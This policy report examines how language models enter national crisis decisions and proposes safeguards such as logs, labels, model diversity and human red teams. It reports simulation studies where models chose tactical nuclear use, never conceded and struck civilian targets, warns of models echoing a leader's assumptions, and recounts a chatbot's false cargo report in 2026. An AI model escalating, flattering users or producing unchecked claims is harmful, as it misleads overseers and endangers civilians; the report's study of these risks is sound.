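# Safeguards for using language models in national crisis decision-making

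## How do language models enter a crisis decision, and where could a safeguard act?

A crisis decision is a choice national leaders make about force, alert levels, threats or concessions, under time pressure and threat of war. Leaders rarely make one from first-hand knowledge. In *AI and Expertise*, an essay for the CIA, Martin (the pen name of a counterintelligence analyst) describes intelligence as delegation. Decision-makers delegate observation, and much of the interpretation, to people who can intercept the message or photograph the missile site. A language model is an AI system, trained on text, that answers questions, summarises and drafts in ordinary language. When intelligence officers and staffs use one, they delegate part of this work to it.

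Most proposals and programmes limit the model to decision support, in which it provides analysis, summaries or options to a person who keeps the authority to decide. Such use is already common in the United States. About 1.5 million people at the Department of Defense use its AI platform, according to *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026). In April 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, disclosed that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) said AI alone wrote the report. There is no public information on how much of this output reaches a president during a crisis.

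### One report on its way to the leader

Suppose that China has blockaded Taiwan and a US listening post picks up a message in which an officer of a Chinese landing brigade asks for fuel by Thursday. The recording is broken up, and the same brigade sent a similar request before an exercise in the spring, so the message could point to an invasion or a drill. Much depends on whether the president is told about that uncertainty along with the message.

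An intercepted message starts as one of thousands that a model can translate, sort and flag. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA looks to AI to help analysts sift through vast data troves* that the National Security Agency, which collects foreign communications, wants AI for this job, and that its cybersecurity chief said the tools can speed up work that takes days or weeks. Errors at this stage are small and hard to see. The model may rank the message so low that no analyst opens it, or it may translate a word as "deployment" when it could also mean "movement", leaving later readers no sign of the ambiguity.

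An analyst then condenses the message and a dozen other reports into a page or two. Ellis said the CIA's planned AI "coworkers" would help analysts draft key judgments, edit for clarity and check drafts against the agency's tradecraft standards, but would not do the analysts' thinking (Defense One, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026). By 2024, thousands of analysts across the US intelligence agencies already had Osiris, a CIA tool that writes annotated summaries of open-source material (*On Large Language Models in National Security Applications*, 2024). The same article warned that invented content could be catastrophic even in a summary, if the summary informs senior decisions. In the Taiwan case, a summary might name a port of departure that no source reported.

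A summary can also mislead even when every sentence is accurate, because it omits the broken recording and the spring exercise. Human analysts lose caveats too. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* notes that the alternative hypotheses an analyst considered, and the source biases the analyst weighed, are not passed on with the finished document. The article proposes AI as a remedy, since well-designed tools could log each step of the analysis for later readers to search. That seems partly right, but a minister with four minutes will read the summary and not the log.

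Models can next enter the decision when staff draft a paper setting out options. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a staff officer at US European Command who feeds a model data on Russian troop movements and asks it for deterrent options to put to the commander. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) distinguishes this use from the earlier ones, because a tool that gathers and displays battlefield data improves awareness, while a tool that suggests courses of action changes the choices the commander sees. The typical failure is that the list of options is too narrow. Asked for ways to deter a landing, a model might competently suggest a naval escort, a bomber flight and a cyber operation. It may leave out asking Beijing what the brigade is doing, or waiting until Friday, because nobody requested such options.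 Yet *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* points out that crisis bargaining often requires leaders to slow a problem down so that tempers can cool.

The wording of a request can also affect a model's answer. In tests for *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models mostly took more risk when the prompt described a crisis in terms of losses, though they almost never chose the most escalatory option. A model may also leave part of a request unanswered. In a 2024 Taiwan Strait game, a model playing the US National Security Council ignored specific questions, according to the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024).

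The briefing paper goes to a meeting of senior officials, which in Washington is usually the National Security Council. Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, led a group of technology and regional experts through a hypothetical blockade of Taiwan and asked what an AI adviser would change. They concluded that it could break up groupthink by challenging the preferred strategy and widening the range of options, but could also make groupthink worse if officials trusted it too much. One participant compared it to having Henry Kissinger at the table, and a mid-level expert may well not raise an unwelcome idea in front of such an adviser.

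If the State Department, the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies all draft their papers for a meeting with the same model, the papers may agree because of the model rather than because the agencies reached the same view independently. No single official can see this problem. Chivvis and Kavanagh add that the agency that builds and owns the best system could gain influence over the others, since the system is likely to reflect its developers' assumptions.

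The leader is the last point of entry and may put questions to a model directly. DiNapoli (2026), in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, expects a model built around the Oval Office that could reshape decision-making and presidential records. The main danger at this point is that the model will agree with the user's view. A president who asks "Why are they about to land?" has already assumed that a landing is coming, and a model that tends to go along with its user will give reasons to believe it. Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, fears that AI will hand leaders back their own assumptions "with the authority of objective analysis".

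Real crises are less orderly than this sequence. Officials call each other, and raw intercepts sometimes go straight to senior leaders. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, proposes that collection, analysis and dissemination should run at the same time, with people and AI exchanging information continuously. Such a system would have fewer hand-overs at which someone could stop and check the information.

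### Why the person who decides may still be steered

Keeping a human in the loop, the usual reassurance, means that a person must act before a process can continue. It does not specify what information that person may rely on. In the Taiwan example, the president could fully satisfy the rule by ordering the naval escort in person after careful thought, even if the page they were working from no longer mentioned the spring exercise.

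Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, makes this worse. It can lead people to act on a wrong output or to miss something because the machine did not flag it. Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, a research note in *Studies in Intelligence*, expects the pressure to be greatest in crises, when analysts who are short of time or have a heavy workload may accept AI-generated content uncritically. She also argues that the model influences analysts before they reach any conclusion, by how it frames the problem and builds the options.

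Omissions are harder to guard against than unsupported claims. An official who doubts the port of departure can ask for the source and delete the sentence if there is none, but nothing in the text shows that an option is missing. To find it, someone has to work through the problem separately and compare the results, which takes the time and staff that the model was meant to save.

People may not notice that they have followed a model. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a randomised trial in which 50 specialists in causal inference worked with an AI agent. A coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent favoured. The specialists chose that option 86% of the time, and only 15% mentioned the agent when they justified their choices. The task was data analysis, with no crisis and no superior in the room, and both options were sound, so following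 the agent was not an error. But options papers consist largely of choices between defensible courses, and if a model consistently swayed those choices in one direction, a reviewer would find no mistake.

Some evidence points the other way. When Chivvis and Kavanagh offered their experts a hypothetical AI assistant, the experts immediately asked how it worked and why it recommended what it did, and they weighed its advice against that of the people around the table. Their questions slowed the discussion. Officials ought to behave this way, but it is less clear that they would at three in the morning, with a familiar tool that had been right for two years. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares automation bias at the US Military Academy with that of the general public, since results from one group may not apply to another. Chivvis and Kavanagh doubt that keeping a human in the loop would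 be enough to stop the AI from "effectively running the show".

### Five safeguards and where each one acts

Researchers and officials have proposed five main kinds of safeguard.

- **Bans in nuclear decisions.** A ban keeps AI out of some part of nuclear command and control, the people, procedures and equipment by which a state warns, orders and restrains its nuclear forces. Most simply it acts at the leader's decision, by reserving the order to a human, and it reaches the summary and the options only if its text covers advice as well.
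- **Logs and labels.** A log is a stored record of which model staff consulted, what they asked, what it answered and who used the answer; a provenance label is a mark on a document showing which parts an AI produced. Labels act at each hand-over from the analyst's summary onwards, while logs collect evidence at every step and mostly serve the people who investigate afterwards.
- **Several models instead of one.** Model diversity means consulting models from different developers, so that one model's error is less likely to go unnoticed. It acts at the summary and the options paper, where staff can lay the answers side by side.
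- **Human-only red teams.** A human-only red team challenges the prevailing analysis without using AI tools, and it works best with an AI-free channel, a line of analysis from source to decision-maker that contains no AI output. It acts between the options paper and the meeting, while there is still time to add a missing option.
- **Training for leaders.** Leaders and their senior staff practise with models before a crisis and learn where the tools fail and what to ask of them. The training takes place months ahead, and its effect comes at the meeting and the final decision.

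Different failures call for different safeguards on this list. A second model may expose an invented port of departure, because it is unlikely to invent the same one. It gives less protection against a common-cause error, a mistake that several systems make because they share data, methods or assumptions. In *AI in Government*, the blogger prue (2025) describes a hypothetical case, which prue calls somewhat absurd, in which models from different laboratories, trained on overlapping material, all interpret a series of minor military drills as preparation for war. Leaders accustomed to good advice do not question the uniformly urgent warnings. A red team working from the raw intercept would be more likely to recover the spring exercise than a fourth or fifth model working from the same summary.

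Labels mark the text a model wrote, so they do not show where the model removed a caveat.

The time available also limits which safeguards can be used. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* explains that a nuclear decision is meant to come at the end of a long process with many interdependent systems. Leaders may have days or weeks for it, but they may have only minutes if they plan to launch on warning of an incoming attack. A red team can't convene in minutes, so the only safeguards left are those the government settled beforehand: the ban, the training and the design of the warning system.

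Pfaff's note includes four of the five safeguards. She recommends separating AI contributions from human ones and describing the prompts, requiring dissent and devil's advocacy, using several models alongside human judgment, teaching analysts the limits of AI, and keeping audit logs. Her subject is intelligence analysis, so she does not discuss nuclear bans. She also does not require dissenters to work without AI. The CIA's journal published the note, but with a disclaimer that it reflects her views and not official positions.

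### What it means to adopt a safeguard

People sometimes say that a government "has" a safeguard, whether it is a binding law or only a recommendation in a journal. This report uses six terms to distinguish such cases.

| Status | What it means |
|---|---|
| Proposed | Someone has recommended the measure, and nobody has to follow it. |
| In agency policy | A department or agency has ordered its own staff to follow it, and can change the order itself. |
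| In a presidential directive | A president, or another country's head of government, has ordered agencies to follow it, and can rescind the order without a vote. |
| In statute | The legislature has made it law, and repeal takes another law. |
| Shown in practice | Public evidence, such as an audit or an exercise record, shows staff carrying it out. |
| Withdrawn | The measure once bound agencies, and the authority behind it has since rescinded it. |

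A measure may be required by a rule, practised by staff, or both. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, ordered the Director of National Intelligence and the defence secretary to develop and implement an AI curriculum for national security personnel within 120 days (by 3 October). The order requires a curriculum, but it does not show that anyone has been trained, or that the trainees include the people who would advise a president in a crisis.

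NSPM-11 is also the clearest case of safeguards being withdrawn. It rescinded National Security Memorandum 25 of October 2024, the first US presidential memorandum on AI in national security, and the accompanying guidance, so safeguards that rested only on those documents no longer apply. Agencies may have copied some of them into their own rules, where they can remain in force until the agencies rewrite those rules. NSPM-11 directs agencies to rewrite any rules that conflict with the new policy.

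The public record is also deliberately incomplete. NSPM-11 called for a classified annex on sensitive national security issues within 90 days, and other states keep comparable rules secret. When no published document requires a safeguard, outsiders can say only that there is no public evidence of it. For example, they can't tell whether a classified order requires labels on every AI-drafted paragraph in the president's briefing.

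## What evidence shows that model advice needs safeguards?

The evidence comes from simulated crises and from a few reported errors in US military operations in 2026. In the simulations, recommendations often change when staff use a different model, reword the question, or even repeat the same question. The reported error most similar to advising leaders was a false intelligence report, prepared with AI, that nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship. There is still no publicly known case of a national leader making a worse decision because of a model's advice.

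### Models that play governments

Two studies from 2024 began this research. In one, Rivera and colleagues built a wargame in which one language model made the decisions for eight invented countries over 14 days. Each day it chose every country's actions from a list of 27, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. They tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, from three starting points (neutral, an invasion and a cyberattack), and ran each simulation ten times. According to the summary in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, every model escalated at first, none later de-escalated the crisis, and the escalation followed no predictable pattern. GPT-4-Base escalated most, and was the only one of the five that had not been trained using people's ratings of a model's answers.

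Lamparth and colleagues gave the same US-China crisis, without nuclear options, to national security experts and to players simulated by language models. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts, while Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, write only that they "can be" more aggressive. Both report that changes to the scenario shifted the models' answers. The 2024 models are long out of date, but the comparison is still useful because the later simulations described here have no human players.

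*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* tested how much of this behaviour a user without technical skill could remove. It reran Rivera's neutral scenario with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model the researchers chose because they expected it to escalate readily. It ran each treatment ten times and scored each action from -2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack.

The first treatment lowered the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 1.0 to 0.01. This cut the average escalation score by 48%, from 6.37 to 3.33. The second treatment added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. An instruction to think privately about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57%, and nuclear actions fell from an already low 0.08 per country per game to zero. A short summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8%.

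The study concludes that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but its results do not support so strong a conclusion. The game did not measure whether countries achieved their aims, so a lower score does not mean better advice; a government that never escalates may fail to deter an attack. Even under the best prompt, the crisis grew worse, though more slowly. And if 50 words in a prompt can make a model more cautious, different wording could presumably make it more aggressive. The wording of a prompt is therefore a policy choice, and someone other than its author should be able to inspect it.

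Payne, of King's College London, used much stronger models and a harsher game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then separately chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 possible actions ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

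Claude used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the game occasionally replaced a move with a more extreme one to simulate an accident.

Two of Payne's other results matter more for advice. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario. Also, no model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. Payne suggests that training may make escalation easier to learn than concession, or that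 the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

Drinkall studied which targets language models choose once fighting has begun. In 90 simulations across three regions, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 all targeted civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. Llama averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The models also tolerated more simulated civilian casualties in later turns than in early ones. Drinkall does not claim to predict how systems adapted for military use would behave. The results concern targeting, so they provide little evidence of how a model would advise a leader on whether to fight.

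### Models that recommend an action

The closest test of model advice comes from Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and at the company Scale AI. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons, and asked eight American and Chinese models to recommend what a named state should do. They varied the state and the wording to produce 9,514 prompts and put each one to every model five times, which yielded about 380,000 answers.

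In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, or the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force. Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Models recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model. On average, they recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because some states do plan to threaten nuclear use early.

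The models were also inconsistent. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% some runs recommended a nuclear option while others did not. Two staff officers who each asked the same question once might therefore bring different advice to a meeting, one a nuclear threat and the other a conventional one. Some of this inconsistency can probably be fixed, because the researchers set the temperature at 1, and a lower temperature narrowed the spread of results in the Mistral experiment.

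But consistency alone would not make the advice safe. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model, with five matching answers on 72% of escalation prompts, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers. Caution in one area also does not guarantee caution in another. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, yet its answers rejected cooperation on arms control more often than those of five of the other seven models. An agency that tested a model only on escalation would learn little about how it might advise a negotiator.

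### How far the simulations apply to real advice

In the games of Rivera and Payne, the model's choice took effect immediately. When a model only advises, officials can reject its recommendation, and none of these simulations measured what officials would do. Separate experiments examine how people respond to advice. A high rate of nuclear threats in a simulation is therefore not an estimate of how often a government would make them.

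Some of the games also reward escalation. Payne's games had winners and losers, and several scenarios put a regime's survival at stake or gave it reason to fear a first strike. A player that made concessions could expect to lose. Jensen and colleagues tested part of this concern by adding statements that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. The share of nuclear recommendations rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points for GPT-5.2 and GLM. Dramatic wording thus explains some of the escalation, but the other five models showed no significant change.

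Fixed lists of actions are another problem, because they leave out much of what diplomats do, such as consulting allies, sending a private signal or asking for more information. When Jensen and colleagues reran a sample of prompts with "None of the above" as an option, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers and 14 of 24 arms control answers. All 14 of those proposed conditional cooperation.

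This weakens the most alarming reading of Payne's result, that models are unable to suggest concessions. It seems more likely that they avoid concessions when the task looks like a contest. That is only partly reassuring, since officials may well describe a real crisis to the model as a contest.

Results also vary by model and language. In a 2025 benchmark by Jensen and other colleagues, seven models answered questions about 400 scenarios and were most aggressive when acting for the United States or the United Kingdom. In the 2026 benchmark, most models chose nuclear options least often for the United States. These results do not contradict each other because the benchmarks measured different things, but neither supports a general rule about which states get aggressive advice. Jensen and colleagues also cite Touchent's finding that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when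 they reason in Japanese than in English. Developers have since replaced many of the models in these studies, and a government system with its own instructions, documents and tools could behave differently again.

The best-supported finding is that models' answers vary. This variation appears in studies from 2024 to 2026, both when models played governments and when they recommended actions, and an official who reads only one answer cannot see it. The evidence that models are inherently warlike is much weaker.

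### AI errors in the 2026 US operations

During the war with Iran in spring 2026, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed the episode on 18 September. US forces prepared to intercept the ship. Officials called off the operation after they found that an analyst's AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo, according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), a wire report of CNN's story carried by The Straits Times. CNN relied on anonymous sources, one of whom called the intelligence "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". US Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the region, did not immediately comment.

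This was a failure of advice. The error entered during the analyst's work, much like the invented port of departure in the Taiwan example, and the report's recipients began to act on it. People caught the error in time, but the published details do not explain what made them look again, which is the most useful thing a designer of safeguards could learn. *"Entirely False" Cargo Identification* (Brittiney V, 2026), a campaigning newsletter and a weak source, adds that the analyst used AI again to format the claim as a standard intelligence report. If that is right, the familiar format gave readers a reason to trust a claim that nobody had checked.

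The other prominent case concerns targeting. In late February 2026, a US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, Iran. *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, published by The Decoder, estimates that 120 children died, while a New York Times report cited by Common Dreams estimates at least 175 deaths. People suspected early on that AI was involved because US forces were reportedly using it to select targets on a large scale for the first time. House Democrats asked whether the Maven Smart System, a military AI targeting platform, had identified the school as a target, and whether a person had verified it.

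Most of what has emerged since points to human error and problems with data. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed human error. According to Military Times, CNN reported that Central Command had drawn up the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information that did not show the school. According to The Decoder, the Los Angeles Times found that investigators had identified two central failures: a missed note from an intelligence analyst and systems that did not share information.

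These accounts do not settle what part AI played in the strike. According to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*, Admiral Brad Cooper said that forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets and that humans approved the strike. If so, human approval did not prevent it. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September, speaking generally, said approval may not be enough when AI shortens the time to intervene.

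Both cases appear in a September 2026 letter from Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, the senior Democrats on the Senate's intelligence, armed services and defence spending panels. They asked the defence secretary and the Director of National Intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to examine the cases and look for other serious, undisclosed failures of AI-enabled targeting. They also criticised the withdrawal of the 2024 memorandum, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026).

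The letter requests an investigation and relies on public reports, so it adds no independent confirmation. IANS notes that the material the senators released does not establish the failures. As of early December 2026, no inspector general appears to have published findings on either incident, and any findings may stay secret. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General lists a February 2026 evaluation of how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had integrated Maven, but the report is classified.

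### Which safeguard each finding supports

None of these studies compared decisions made with and without one of the five safeguards, so they support the safeguards only indirectly. Some of that support is weak.

| Finding | Safeguard it supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A false report nearly led to the boarding of a Chinese ship | An AI-free check against the original sources; labels and logs that show what the chatbot contributed | Anonymous sources, and no clear account of how officials caught the error |
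| The same model gives different answers to the same question (Jensen and colleagues) | Logs that record the prompt, model version and settings; training staff to ask more than once | A lower temperature might remove part of the variation |
| Different models recommend different actions (Jensen and colleagues) | Consulting several models, so that staff see the disagreement | Models that disagree about what to do may still share factual errors |
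| No model made a concession (Payne) | A human-only red team that looks for missing options | The game rewarded winning |
| Models recommend nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of escalation answers (Jensen and colleagues) | A nuclear ban that covers advice as well as launch orders | No human answers for comparison |
| A short instruction cut escalation by 57% (*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*) | Training in how to question a model; logs of prompts | One small model, and no measure of whether the advice was good |
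| Outdated data reportedly contributed to the Minab strike | None of the five directly | A targeting case in which AI's role is unsettled |

Several findings also support testing a model before staff rely on it, a measure outside the five. Drinkall offers his simulations as a template for such tests, and Jensen and colleagues want agencies to evaluate the complete system, including its instructions, documents and tools. An agency would have to repeat the tests whenever the developer changed the model.

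## What did governments change after computers gave false warnings of nuclear attack?

On 9 November 1979, and again on 3 and 6 June 1980, screens at US command posts showed Soviet missile attacks that were not happening. Staff recognised the error within minutes each time. Afterwards the Department of Defense changed how it tested software, how it checked messages and what evidence officers needed before they moved forces. These changes are the best-documented case of a government repairing its safeguards after machine errors that could have led to war, although the warning systems produced a narrower kind of output than a language model does.

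### How the warning system worked

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a US-Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, collected data from satellites and radars. It passed its analysis to three other command posts: Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and a reserve centre in Maryland.

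The system's main protection was having two physically different kinds of sensor, a principle called dual phenomenology. Satellites detected the heat of a burning rocket motor, and minutes later radars tracked the missile itself. A hot spot on the ground might cause a false satellite detection, but there would be no missile for the radars to track. The satellites and the newest radars for submarine-launched missiles also sent their data straight to all four posts, so SAC and the Pentagon could check NORAD's analysis against that data. Data from the other radars reached them only through NORAD.

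A land-based missile took about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine could take much less. Officers spent that time in telephone conferences at three levels. Senators Hart and Goldwater counted these conferences in their investigative report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980).

| Conference | Who took part | Number, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
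| Missile display | Duty officers at the four command posts | 3,703 routine, plus 147 about a possible threat to North America |
| Threat assessment | More senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who could order steps to protect forces | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior officials, including the president | None, in this period or before |

Two of the four threat assessment conferences concerned real objects, and the other two concerned attacks that existed only in the computers. On 3 October 1979, a radar wrongly identified a falling rocket body as a submarine-launched missile. The Pentagon telephoned William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, at four in the morning. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he said the call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five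 minutes". On 15 March 1980, the Soviet Union fired training missiles, and the possible paths of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980).

### November 1979: an exercise that looked real

Shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November, the screens showed a massive Soviet strike, which the National Security Archive puts at 1,400 missiles. Simulated attack data, meant for testing NORAD's computers, had entered the live warning system. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. The Archive's guide to the declassified documents, *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), calls that a distortion. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

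The Pentagon immediately convened a threat assessment conference. At least ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Missile crews received a preliminary warning, according to Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. Accounts differ about the bombers. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, their crews went to their planes, but Defence Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that no nuclear forces went on higher alert.

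Brown explains in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell from their display that the attack was false. But within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that the direct sensor data did not match the display. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles in flight, but the satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and the radars were tracking no missiles. The conference dismissed the attack in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, counting until NORAD's formal assessment.

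### June 1980: a failed chip

On 28 May 1980 SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the Maryland centre's showed 9,000. Nobody raised an alert. The same fault returned at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June and lasted much longer. Hart and Goldwater's account and the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter, together give this sequence:

- **At the start,** SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, and the count quickly rose to 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch.
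- **Within two minutes,** SAC's duty controller ordered bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The screen then cleared, and the crews shut the engines down but stayed aboard.
- **After six minutes,** SAC's screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles.
- **After twelve minutes,** the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles, and its duty officer convened a missile display conference. Shortly afterwards the screen showed 220 land-based missiles, all of which had supposedly already landed.
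- **After 32 minutes,** the Pentagon closed a threat assessment conference that the duty officer had called in the meantime. SAC ended its alert a minute later.

Officers at all four posts had concluded long before then that the data were false. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and they differed from post to post. Hart and Goldwater learned that the duty officer called the higher-level threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But calling that conference also set off precautions automatically, so an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack.

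NORAD constantly sent filler messages to other command posts to show that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A 46-cent chip failed and randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and never showed the false numbers, so when the other command posts telephoned for confirmation, NORAD's staff could not see what had been sent to them.

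NORAD added software to catch a repeat, then ran its computers in the same arrangement to find the fault. The fault came back on the afternoon of 6 June, and the new software did not stop it. Screens showed 2,000 missiles at SAC, 6 at the Pentagon and 2,020 in Maryland. SAC's crews started their engines again. A missile display conference opened two minutes after the first false display, and NORAD dismissed the warning during it, but SAC kept its alert going until the seventeenth minute. The General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, later listed this as another threat assessment conference. The White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, puts it below that level.

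One of these alarms may have nearly reached the president. Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at three in the morning and told him first that 250 missiles were on their way, and then 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back and was a minute from telephoning Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's guide dates the call to November 1979. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980, which fits a call at three in the morning better. The story is second-hand, but if it is accurate, Brzezinski heard the reported number of missiles well before he heard about the doubts that officers at the command posts already had.

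### What the Department of Defense changed

Brown first responded, in November 1979, by forbidding anyone to connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. The department then built a separate test facility for $16 million. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the alarm, but its superiors had refused for lack of funds.

While the $16 million facility was still unfinished, test data passed as real twice more, on 5 and 6 March 1980. In the second case, someone at a ground station in Australia set a switch in the wrong position. No forces reacted. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), every user had received 72 hours' notice of the test, warning lights were on at NORAD and all the posts shared an open telephone line, so they recognised the mistake immediately, even without the new facility.

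The June alarms led to more changes. Most of those below come from Hart and Goldwater and from GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

| Fault | Change |
|---|---|
| Test data could enter the live system | A separate test facility, and advance notice of tests |
| Messages that checked the line looked like warnings with zeros in them | A new format with no space for a number of missiles |
| Nothing confirmed that an outgoing message matched the data behind it | Software that traced each message through its preparation, and error-detecting codes |
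| NORAD could not see what it was sending | A display of outgoing messages, an alarm when a real warning went out, and release by NORAD's commander |
| SAC's duty officer had to alert crews on any sign of attack | Under most conditions, a comparison of NORAD's data with the direct sensor data first |
| The other posts depended on one faulty NORAD computer | A backup with completely different hardware and software |
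| False data could spread faster than a correction | A secure telephone link between the posts, to stay open until a review of the system was complete |

With the error-detecting code, the sending computer calculates a short number from a message's contents and attaches it to the message. The receiving computer repeats the calculation, and if the results differ, the message has changed in transit.

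The "Voice Tell" telephone link let an officer override a false computer indication by speaking to the other posts, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated two days after the first June alarm. *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper from the National Security Archive, records that the Joint Chiefs also redefined the conferences.

In the most important change, the Joint Chiefs ordered commanders on 12 and 27 June not to raise their forces' readiness or move them in response to computer-generated threat data unless direct sensor data confirmed the threat. The order appears in a Pacific Command history published by the National Security Archive, but its full wording is still secret. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980) describes a conference call that explained the procedures to every command, but the version released in January 2025 leaves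 out the instructions. By 1985, when a launch warning arrived, NORAD's director contacted the sensor sites immediately while the Pentagon opened a missile display conference, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*.

These checks had drawbacks. The backup computer lacked some of the displays NORAD used to assess an attack in detail, and waiting for confirmation used up time that bombers needed to escape. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a naval officer's thesis (Marsh, 1985), explains that if a rule makes retaliation against a false attack less likely, it also makes failure to respond to a real one more likely. This trade-off holds while the evidence stays the same. A second kind of sensor adds evidence, so it can reduce both errors, which is a good reason to prefer it to telling officers to be more cautious.

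Hart and Goldwater also recommended that the people who decide whether an attack is under way stay separate from those who respond to it, though they admitted that there had been little formal study of the question. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, Odom wanted an outside commission because he did not think the Joint Chiefs and SAC should review the failures alone. Brown set up a task force of computer experts.

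### The Soviet and Russian alarms

The Soviet Union had less data to check a warning against when it had a false alarm on 26 September 1983. Shortly after midnight in Moscow, a new satellite system signalled that several missiles had left American bases. The sun, a satellite and the missile fields had lined up so that high clouds reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensor. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, refused to pass the alert to his superiors. According to Forden, he explained that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles".

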